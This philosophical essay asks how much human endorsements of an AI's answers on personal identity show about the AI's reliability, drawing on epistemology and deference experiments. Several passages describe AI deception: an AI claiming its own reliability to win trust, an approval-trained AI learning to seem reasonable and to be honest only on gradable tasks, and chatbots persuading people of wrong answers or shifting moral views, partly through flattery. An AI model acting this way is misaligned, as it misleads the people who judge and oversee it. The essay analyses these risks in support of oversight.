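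Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a test a *no-lose investigation*. In his example, the King of England hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man, and orders him to describe his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. Every story he tells happens to be true, but the King still has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, because he would have heard equally convincing stories if it were false.

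Probability theory supports Titelbaum's view. Your credence before an investigation should already average over its possible results, just as your credence in rain should average over the forecasts you might hear. So if no result could lower your credence, none can raise it. An official who knows that all twenty philosophers will defer is in the King's position before she opens any of their reports, so reading their endorsements should not raise her confidence in the AI's reliability.

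Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Vogel would forbid using a rule to establish the rule's own reliability. Jonathan Weisberg proposes that you can't reach a conclusion through an intermediate step if your starting points don't support that conclusion by themselves. Cohen objects that both proposals would stop Roxanne on the first day, although their defenders want to block only her final inference. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply to Weisberg that some reasoning of this kind is acceptable and that modest restrictions are enough. David James Barnett thinks a source's testimony about itself presents no special problem. In his view, Roxanne had no reason to trust the gauge about anything, so she should never have believed its fuel readings.

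Even philosophers with excellent reasons to trust the AI, who may be justified in adopting its answers, don't confirm its reliability by endorsing them. They are more like Starla, a newspaper reader in an example of Weisberg's, than like Roxanne. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident that the second sentence will be true. Weisberg says she isn't entitled to even this small increase. Cohen explains that she had good reason to think the first sentence was true before she read it, and that reading it told her only what it said.

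The official's situation also differs from bootstrapping because Roxanne knows that she has never looked inside the tank, while the official doesn't know whether the philosophers have examined the arguments closely. The philosophers are separate people with their own training, so their agreement can look like an independent check, as if Roxanne had measured the fuel with a dipstick. But it is such a check only if they would have been less likely to agree when the AI was wrong.

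An AI could also write an essay arguing for its own reliability, as Greenblatt suggested AIs might do before people defer to them. David James Barnett calls trusting a source's claim that it is reliable *self-verification*, and distinguishes it from bootstrapping. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes him. If the three types are equally common, the answer should raise Raymond's credence from 33% to only 40%, because it rules out half of the fools but none of the knaves, who also always say "yes". An undeserving AI that was trying to gain people's trust would likewise claim to be reliable. If philosophers then endorsed its essay out of deference, their endorsements would add no evidence beyond the AI's own claim.

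A philosopher can make the official's mistake about her own beliefs. If she looks back at twenty answers she took from the AI, she will believe them all, and may conclude that the AI has never been wrong. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, argues that we shouldn't rely on the same thinking whose reliability we are assessing. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, he considers someone who works out a sum in their head and gets 43. Reflecting that they got 43 shouldn't make them more confident in the answer, but learning that a reliable friend also got 43 should. Likewise, the philosopher shouldn't become more confident in the AI because she believes answers she took from it.

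A philosopher is most at risk of treating her agreement with the AI as evidence of its reliability if she has forgotten that her belief came from it. Titelbaum limits his principle to people who don't lose relevant evidence between the start and end of an investigation. A philosopher who picked up her view of duplication from the AI in spring may by autumn believe she has always held it, and be impressed when another of the AI's essays agrees with her.

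### What the decision to trust is worth

Roxanne uses the gauge that came with her car, but the philosophers decided to trust the AI, perhaps after vetting it. With the same figures as before (vetters pass 80% of reliable AIs and 40% of useless ones), one philosopher's decision doubles the official's odds, raising her confidence that the AI is reliable from 70% to 82%. She should count that decision once, however many answers the philosopher endorses. If one philosopher had endorsed all twenty essays, doubling the odds for each would wrongly multiply them by about a million.

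In the example, twenty philosophers each endorsed one essay, so the official may have up to twenty decisions to count. If each philosopher had tested the AI separately, in ways that fail independently, the official should multiply the odds by a million, which is more than twenty proven answers would justify. But all of that evidence would come from the tests. The philosophers more likely relied on much the same published scores and reputation. If they all relied on a single set of results, their twenty decisions together provide no more evidence than one would.

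The 80% and 40% may also be too optimistic for philosophy. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, defines a *cognitive island* as a field in which only an expert can tell who the other experts are. Outsiders can't test such a field directly or through another field that depends on it. He considers morality and aesthetics likely examples, and perhaps philosophy. He still sees some hope for vetting advisers there, since someone can notice that an adviser keeps producing better arguments than her own.

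But Nguyen warns that people on a cognitive island use their own judgment to choose experts, so those with bad judgment will tend to choose bad experts, who then make it worse. He calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and says it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Suppose that most philosophers share a mistaken intuition about duplicates. They might then endorse 80% of the AIs that share it and only 40% of those that don't. Their endorsement of an AI should then halve our odds that it is reliable on this question.

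### Answers that nobody refused

Philosophers who defer would still refuse to endorse something absurd, such as an essay concluding that nobody survives a night's sleep. Since nobody refused, the official can infer that they found nothing that absurd.

Suppose that a reliable AI gives an absurd answer 1% of the time and a useless AI does so 5% of the time, and that philosophers refuse absurd answers and endorse all others. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Twenty endorsements without a refusal have a combined ratio of about 2.3, which raises the official's confidence that the AI is reliable from 70% to 84%. If the philosophers had refused one of the twenty answers, her confidence would have fallen to about 51%.

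This evidence accumulates, unlike one philosopher's decision to trust the AI. After 100 answers without a refusal, the factor would be about 60. But the evidence counts only against the kind of unreliable AI that says absurd things. Cohen makes the same point about the coloured cards. If their colours had kept changing as he looked at them, he would have had a reason to doubt his eyes, so their stability is slight evidence that his eyes are working. But the cards would have seemed just as stable if red things always looked green to him.

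An AI can also be wrong in a plausible and consistent way. Suppose that a useless AI is equally likely to be careless, giving absurd answers 5% of the time, or polished, giving them as rarely as a reliable AI does. Twenty answers without a refusal then multiply the odds that the AI is reliable rather than useless by about 1.4, and no number of them could multiply those odds by more than 2. Developers have good reason to remove absurd answers before they release a model, so most unreliable AIs that reach philosophers may be polished.

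The 1% and 5% could even be reversed. True answers to philosophical questions may seem absurd to many people. If so, an AI with excellent judgment would shock its readers more often than an AI that had learned what they find reasonable.

### Does science rest on trust too?

Scientists also take a great deal on trust. An engineer who designs a nuclear reactor relies on particle physics that she could not derive, and the physicists rely on statisticians. Someone may object that if trusting a source can't confirm its reliability, then people have no good reason to believe most of science.

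Nguyen explains how people can have good reasons to trust experts without understanding the science. They can't judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. They can't judge particle physics directly either, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. These chains of trust end in results that would probably have been different if the experts had been wrong. People still need trust to get from one field to another, but they don't have to count that trust as evidence that it is warranted.

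Scientists also test one another's claims when they use them. A biologist who trusts a supplier's label on an enzyme is deferring, but her experiment will probably fail if the label is wrong. The philosophers' endorsements are not tested in this way. If the ministry permits the duplicating machine because the AI says that people survive it, the duplicates will say that they feel fine, but both sides in the dispute about survival expected that, so it doesn't show whether the AI was right.

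Where science has no such results, the objection has some force, but it counts against relying on that part of science. Nguyen's example is high finance, which outsiders found hard to check until it failed in the mortgage crash. Human philosophers likewise provide no evidence of a famous colleague's good judgment if they agree with her because she is famous, though they provide some if they have tried to make their names by refuting her and failed.

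A harder version of the objection concerns our senses, which we can't check without using them. Titelbaum reports James Van Cleve's argument that any theory of knowledge that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Perhaps we are entitled to trust perception without testing it, because we have nothing to replace it with. We don't depend on an AI in this way. People formed opinions about personal identity for centuries before any AI did, and they can still leave the question open.

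### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes what he calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they do philosophy, and developers modify the AIs to do it better. Once the AIs are somewhat better than most philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. Graders are to reward good reasoning rather than conclusions they share, although a sufficiently bad conclusion can show that the reasoning went wrong. He grants that graders might eventually be unable to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, but thinks it more likely that they will still be able to, since this seems to be true in other fields.

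Grading AIs on their reasoning keeps them from simply learning their graders' opinions. But the grades still measure skill, which philosophers on both sides of a dispute can have. Bentham's Bulldog compares philosophy with biology, where enough competence lets people see that the theory of evolution is true. However, biologists also have fossils and DNA, which would have looked different if the theory were false.

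Even if there are good graders at the bottom of the ladder, adding more generations doesn't make the AI at the top more reliable, because each approval is only as reliable as the grader who gives it. Suppose that half of the AIs in each generation are good judges of philosophy. A good judge approves 80% of good candidates and 40% of bad ones, while a bad judge approves 60% of both. If we are 70% sure that the human graders are good judges, an AI that they approve has a 62% chance of being a good judge. The AI that it approves in turn has a 60% chance, and so does every later one, including an AI with nine generations of approval behind it.

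Bentham's Bulldog could answer that developers improve the AIs at each step, so far more than half of the later ones should be good. That may be right, and the ladder could produce superb philosophers, but we couldn't tell from the grades alone whether it had. If the human graders had a subtle bias toward elegant theories, they would approve AIs that shared it, and those AIs would approve others like themselves. Grades would rise as steadily as if philosophy were improving. Eventually, human philosophers might be unable to follow the essays and would endorse the top AI because the AI below it had. To find out whether the ladder was working, they would have to keep testing later generations in ways that didn't depend on earlier ones, for example by planting errors in arguments and seeing which graders noticed.

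### When AIs agree with one another

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different AIs and trusting them where they converge. He reasons that AIs that were finding the truth would come to agree. This is plausible, but AIs with the same mistaken starting point would also agree, like the people in Zach Barnett's example who all use the same method to judge a chick's sex.

Suppose five AIs give the same answer to a yes/no question, and each is right about such questions 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by about 7.6. If there is instead an even chance that they all reason the same way and were bound to agree, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. A single AI's answer multiplies them by 1.5.

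Too much agreement should make the ministry suspicious. If five AIs were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would all agree on only about 59% of yes/no questions. Agreement on all of twenty questions would be about 38,000 times more probable if they reasoned identically than if they made mistakes independently at that rate. Complete agreement is therefore a poor sign that five AIs are both reliable and independent, and AIs that reason identically could all be wrong together.

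We have a little evidence of how much models agree. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels, Llama got 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of people who had worked without help. These scores fit two explanations. The models may have agreed because both read the excerpts more carefully than the crowdworkers, whose labels were noisy, or because they shared an idea of what the themes meant that differed from most people's.

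Convergence would be more persuasive if the AIs differed in ways relevant to the question. Developers could train them on different texts, give them different starting intuitions and have philosophers from rival schools grade them. If AIs that began with opposite intuitions about duplicates came to agree after studying the same arguments, shared starting points couldn't explain their agreement, though a shared weakness for certain arguments still could.

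### Training on approval

Developers can use people's approval to train an AI as well as to judge it. If they adjust a model to get better ratings, it may learn to be convincing instead of right. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, a 2025 post by a safety researcher writing as joshc, proposes to address this danger by grading AIs on how they investigate a question, such as whether they respond sensibly to evidence and notice important uncertainties. Graders wouldn't need to know the right answer. But joshc concedes that an AI might learn from this to make its reasoning *appear* reasonable, and then tell people what they want to hear once the questions get too hard for them to grade.

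Training also weakens approval as evidence. Suppose that, before training, careful graders would approve 84% of a reliable AI's answers and 60% of a useless one's. Twenty approvals would then multiply the odds that the AI is reliable by about 840. Now suppose the developers adjust whichever AI they have until graders approve 98% of its answers. Both kinds of AI reach 98%, so twenty approvals would leave the odds unchanged, even though the graders never deferred and worked as hard as before. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about character: any AI that developers have trained not to look badly misaligned won't look that way, whether or not it is.

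Training may still have turned a useless AI into a reliable one. To find out, developers need a measure that they didn't train on. The post suggests training AIs only on data from before 2020 and then testing whether they can forecast later events or rediscover later results. An AI that had learned only to sound reasonable would probably fail, so success would be evidence of reliability, at least on such questions. Another commenter doubts that this reliability would carry over to original research. He argues that unless developers severely restrict what the AI knows, it will be able to tell which tasks people know how to grade, and it could do honest work only on those.

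## Finding out who deferred and counting the rest

The third party has eighteen endorsements and two refusals, and their value depends mostly on how many of the philosophers deferred. She could start with how often people defer to AI in general. Researchers have measured this by showing people AI answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. Nobody can do that with an essay on personal identity, but the experiments give her a rough idea of how much deference to expect, and their methods suggest questions she could ask the twenty philosophers.

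### How people respond to wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that tempt the reader into a wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

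Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio of one person's agreement, about 1.16. Someone who already knew the chatbot's answer would learn very little about whether it was right from hearing that a user had adopted it. She would learn more from a refusal, because people rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones, so a refusal divides the odds that the answer is right by nearly three. She can use these ratios without knowing how many people deferred. Some of those who adopted a wrong answer probably took it on trust, some found the explanation convincing, and some would have made the same mistake alone.

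People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot users were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right, but the pattern remained.

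Doctors in another experiment resisted wrong advice more often. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, said whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

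In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases and gave it up in 17. The cited passages seem to have mattered a great deal. Doctors gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

The passages also mattered when the AI was right. Doctors who had been wrong switched to its right answer in 77% of cases when a passage seemed to support it and in 34% when none did. With such a passage, doctors were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to switch when the AI was right as when it was wrong (77% against 65%). Without one, they were about four times as likely (34% against 8%). These ratios rest on few cases, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive.

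Doctors who changed their minds after reading the passages weren't blindly following the AI, but the passages could still have misled them. An essay on personal identity that quotes Parfit at every step might mislead philosophers in the same way.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations on six cases. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second averaged 73.3%.

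Experience with an AI doesn't protect people either, unless they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five science and logic questions with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. The chatbot was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the students felt unsure about, it always disagreed with them.

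| The chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students it persuaded on the fifth, if they had learned the right answers | Students it persuaded on the fifth, if they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no measurable difference to how many students it persuaded. Even after years of discussing personal identity with an AI, a philosopher has also had no feedback.

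### Agreement, change and persuasion

Agreement with wrong answers is the simplest measure of deference, but it counts people who would have been wrong anyway. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an AI's help and once without, four weeks apart. The AI gave a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. Counting all 93 as deference would give a rate of 78%, but the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI in 81 of them and right without it in only 12.

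Dividing the 12 abandoned right diagnoses by all 120 to get a rate of 10% would be just as misleading, because a pathologist can only abandon a right diagnosis if she would have reached one. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right, so the pathologists abandoned at least 31% of those, close to the 35% among the doctors who answered questions about skin diseases.

Chanda and colleagues use two measures that avoid both mistakes. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and an ideal judge would score 100% on both. The doctors scored about 64% on AI reliance and 65% on self-reliance.

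These measures require people to record an answer before they see the AI's. They also need a baseline, because people who are unsure sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence c in her first answer will switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, so a student who is completely unsure switches half the time and one who is certain never does. On the fifth question, the predicted rate of chance switching averaged about 40%. Chanda and colleagues had no such baseline and admit that some doctors may have switched just because they thought about the question again.

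People can change their minds through deference or persuasion, and another experiment by Jones and colleagues partly separates the two. For each student, they chose a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer. Others saw only a one-line message that gave the wrong answer as correct, without any reasons. After the conversation, 42% of students changed their answers, compared with 17% after the message. Only about 2.5% would have switched by chance, so most of those who switched after the message had probably deferred. The conversation's larger effect could have come from the chatbot's arguments, its manner, or both. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

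The third party could run a similar experiment with new philosophers. All of them would first write down whether they think the person survives. She would then give one group the AI's conclusion alone and another group the whole essay. If both groups came to endorse the conclusion about equally often, the essay's arguments would have had little effect. A third group could read an essay in which the same AI argued, on instruction, that the person does *not* survive. If nearly everyone in this group agreed with that essay too, readers would be endorsing whatever the AI concluded, or the AI could make either answer convincing. Either way, their endorsements would be almost no evidence about survival. She would have to hide the instruction from the readers until afterwards, as the researchers did with the students.

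This experiment would tell her how readers behave in general, but not which of the original eighteen deferred.

### Why it isn't enough to ask them

If she asks each philosopher whether he relied on the AI, his answer may be wrong, because he might not know or might be embarrassed to admit it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice was only 0.425, so their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

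People can also misjudge what has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews along with customer reviews. The participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful, even though the AI summaries sometimes affected their opinions more. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about political and social questions with an assistant that suggested slanted text. Their opinions moved towards its position, and most noticed neither the slant nor its influence.

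*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the philosophers' case. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and others with a chatbot given no such instructions. Only the first chatbot changed their ratings, and its effect was larger two weeks later. Yet people rated the two chatbots as equally convincing. If the philosophers are like these participants, asking them which arguments they found convincing won't reveal what changed their minds.

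People may keep following an AI even when they recognise that it is unreliable. The students who had no feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often on the last question.

The third party should ask for evidence that a philosopher could not supply just by trusting the AI. The best evidence is a dated record of what he thought about survival before he read the essay. She could also ask which step he finds weakest and what would follow if it failed, or give him a copy with a deliberate mistake and see if he finds it. These tests have limits, because a philosopher can get objections from another AI and an argument can have a flaw unlike any the tests cover.

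### Believing one thing and testifying to another

A philosopher may have excellent reasons to follow the AI. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, explains how she can do so and still be useful to the third party. He describes a doctor whom a patient asks for a second opinion. If she respects the first doctor, his diagnosis should affect what she believes. But the patient wants to know what she makes of the symptoms and test results on their own. So she reports the diagnosis she would reach from this evidence alone, even if she doesn't believe it once she takes his diagnosis into account.

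Dellsén uses a distinction between belief and acceptance that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew in 1992. To *believe* a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to *accept* it is to have a policy of treating it as given in a particular context. People can adopt such a policy at will and can accept a claim in one context but not in another. *Expert acceptance* is what someone treats as given when she speaks as an individual expert. Jurors do something similar when they leave hearsay out of their verdict, although it may affect what they privately believe.

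Experts are autonomous in Dellsén's sense to the extent that other experts' acceptance of a claim doesn't directly influence their own. They can still learn from one another's evidence and arguments if they assess these themselves. This lets Dellsén agree with Zagzebski that ignoring other people's opinions when forming a *belief* would be irrational. He asks experts to set those opinions aside only when they testify.

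The philosopher could therefore be 70% sure that the person survives, because the AI says so, and still report that the essay's fourth step fails. The ministry should hear both, since it needs her overall credence if it wants advice and her own assessment of the argument if it is counting independent judgments.

A philosopher who has read the AI's essay can't easily work out what she would have thought without it. Wang and colleagues found that whichever source people saw first anchored their judgment, and that only the customers' reviews could displace an existing anchor. A doctor giving a second opinion can be anchored too, but the patient can prevent this by not telling her what the first doctor said. Similarly, if the philosopher records her opinion before she opens the essay, the AI can't have influenced it, unless she had already picked up its view elsewhere. An organiser can also hide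 who wrote the essay, because the philosopher can't defer to the AI if she doesn't know that the argument is the AI's.

### Why independent agreement is better evidence

Dellsén also offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. He measures how much their opinions depend on one another by comparing how often they all accept a claim H with how often they would if their opinions were unrelated:

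Dep = P(all accept H) / [P(first accepts H) × P(second accepts H) × …]

A group with a lower value is more autonomous. Dellsén compares two groups that differ in this value but are equal in two other respects:

- each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept H, averaged over the cases where H is true and where it is false;
- if H is true, both groups are equally likely to agree on it.

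He then proves that H is more probable if the more autonomous group agrees on it than if the other group does. The proof uses Bayes' theorem:

P(H | all accept H) = P(H) × P(all accept H | H) / P(all accept H)

The numerator is the same for both groups because they are equally likely to agree on H if it is true. The product in the definition of Dep is also the same, since each expert has an equally accepting counterpart. The group with the lower Dep is therefore less likely to agree overall, and dividing by this smaller probability gives a higher probability for H.

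Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts Dellsén's algebra but not his condition that a more dependent group of experts is no more likely to agree on truths than a less dependent one. The more dependent group agrees more often, so under this condition all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods, and Dellsén gives no reason to assume this. If he had instead assumed that the two groups were equally likely to agree on falsehoods, the more dependent group's agreement would have been the better evidence.

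The table illustrates the objection with pairs of experts who are each right 80% of the time about claims that have a 50% chance of being true.

| How the two experts are related | Both accept H if it is true | Both accept H if it is false | Dep | Probability of H if both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their answers are independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.36 | 94% |
| They accept the same falsehoods | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 76% |
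| They accept the same truths | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 95% |
| One copies the other | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 80% |

Agreement among experts who accept the same truths is much better evidence than agreement among experts who accept the same falsehoods, even though both groups are equally dependent. So Wright is correct that the degree of dependence alone doesn't determine how good the evidence is. We also need to know why the experts agree.

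We know that someone who defers repeats the other's mistakes as readily as their right answers. This makes a pair more likely to agree on truths, which violates Dellsén's condition, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Dellsén allows for such cases with a weaker condition, which requires dependence to increase by a larger factor than the probability of agreeing on a truth. Here dependence increases by a factor of 1.47 and that probability by a factor of 1.25.

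Wright thinks autonomy is valuable for a different reason. Experts who decide for themselves bring more critical viewpoints to a claim, so someone is more likely to notice if it is wrong. This works only if the experts differ. Wright compares the testimony of ten identical experts, each deciding alone, to checking the same evidence ten times.

### Auditing the twenty

Suppose the third party now examines the twenty philosophers one by one. She finds that ten of the eighteen endorsers deferred, five checked the argument, and three had recorded before they read the essay that the person survives. Of the two who refused, one had recorded the opposite answer in advance, and the other found a flaw by a method nobody else used.

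She uses the same figures as before, so a careful reader's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a refusal has one of 1/7. A philosopher who hasn't seen the essay is right 70% of the time, so an answer for survival has a ratio of 7/3 and an answer against it has one of 3/7.

| What the philosopher did | Number | Ratio for each | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Checked the argument and endorsed it | 5 | 3 | 243 |
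| Had recorded the same answer beforehand | 3 | 7/3 | 12.7 |
| Had recorded the opposite answer beforehand | 1 | 3/7 | 0.43 |
| Found a flaw by another method | 1 | 1/7 | 0.14 |
| All twenty | 20 | | 189 |

If she had treated all twenty as careful readers, she would have multiplied the odds of survival by about 7.9 million. The audit reduces that factor to 189, which is still strong evidence. If the AI's word had made her 70% sure of survival, she would now be 99.8% sure.

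But nearly all of this evidence comes from the five who checked. The other fifteen have a combined ratio of 7/9, so they count slightly against survival. The result therefore depends on how independent the five are and how sure she is that they checked.

| What she assumes about the five who checked | Their combined ratio | Ratio for all twenty | Her credence in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| They made their mistakes independently | 243 | 189 | 99.8% |
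| Each has a 20% chance of having deferred after all | 40 | 31 | 98.6% |
| One false argument in five is good enough to fool careful readers | 5.0 | 3.9 | 90% |
| They all used one method, and count as one reader | 3 | 7/3 | 84% |

If all five tested the essay against the same famous thought experiments, they may count as only one, like Wright's identical experts. The eighteen-to-two vote would then be no stronger evidence than the opinion of one philosopher who is right 70% of the time and has never seen the essay.

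The three who recorded their answers in advance may not be independent either. If they all relied on one intuition and so also count as one, the ratio for all twenty falls to 3/7. A third party who was 70% sure before hearing from any philosopher should then be 50% sure, even though eighteen of the twenty agreed with the AI.

Before she multiplies anything, she should show the flaw to the five who checked. If they agree that it is a flaw, they will withdraw their endorsements, and she won't need to weigh five opinions against one. If they can explain why it isn't, the refusal loses most of its value as evidence. A flaw would remove the essay's reason for thinking that the person survives, but it wouldn't show that the person dies, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

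Ten philosophers contribute no evidence in this audit, but they could have if the organisers had asked for their opinions before they read the essay. If six had written that the person survives and four that he doesn't, their answers would have multiplied the odds of survival by (7/3)², or about 5.4. Deferring to the AI afterwards would not have changed that. A philosopher who had recorded that the person dies and later endorsed the essay out of trust would still count as evidence against survival, because her recorded answer has a ratio of 3/7 and her endorsement has a ratio of 1.

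### When the independent judges are weaker than the AI

Independent judges provide evidence that deferential ones can't, but they may be worse judges than the AI. In the experiment on skin diseases, either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, in 219 cases. The AI was right in 171 of them. In 61 of those 171, the doctors kept their wrong answers after seeing the AI's correct one.

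Chanda and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell who was right. A hospital without one might have scored the AI against the doctors' unaided answers and counted all 171 cases as the AI's mistakes. Even a perfect AI would have scored only 70.8% by that measure, because that is how often the doctors were right.

Weak judges can still help measure an AI's overall reliability. If they are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the AI's, they will agree with a reliable AI (right 90% of the time) on 66% of yes/no questions and with a useless one on 50%. Over a few hundred questions, that difference is easy to see. But the judges can't tell which of the AI's disputed answers are right.

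This problem doesn't arise for some questions because better evidence arrives later. During lung surgery, a pathologist may have to decide within minutes, from a frozen slice of tissue, whether a growth is cancer. The laboratory later prepares the tissue properly and makes a final diagnosis. Guo and colleagues scored the frozen-section readings against that diagnosis and found that the pathologists were right 76.8% of the time without the AI and 88.0% with it.

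Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem in another way. A person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The checker ignores who wrote the proof, so it can't defer. It can also be far less capable than the author, because it only has to apply the rules, not find the proof. A person judging a philosophical argument has no such rules for deciding whether a premise is true.

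People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because an AI could prove a theorem that looks like the one they wanted but uses a subtly different definition. This check is usually less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions tend to be much shorter, and readers who don't trust the AI can do it themselves.

Philosophers could translate the essay's argument into formal logic and have the checker test its steps in the same way. But the checker could not test the premise that a person goes wherever their memories and character go. For that premise, the third party would still have only the AI's word and the opinions of philosophers who had judged it for themselves.
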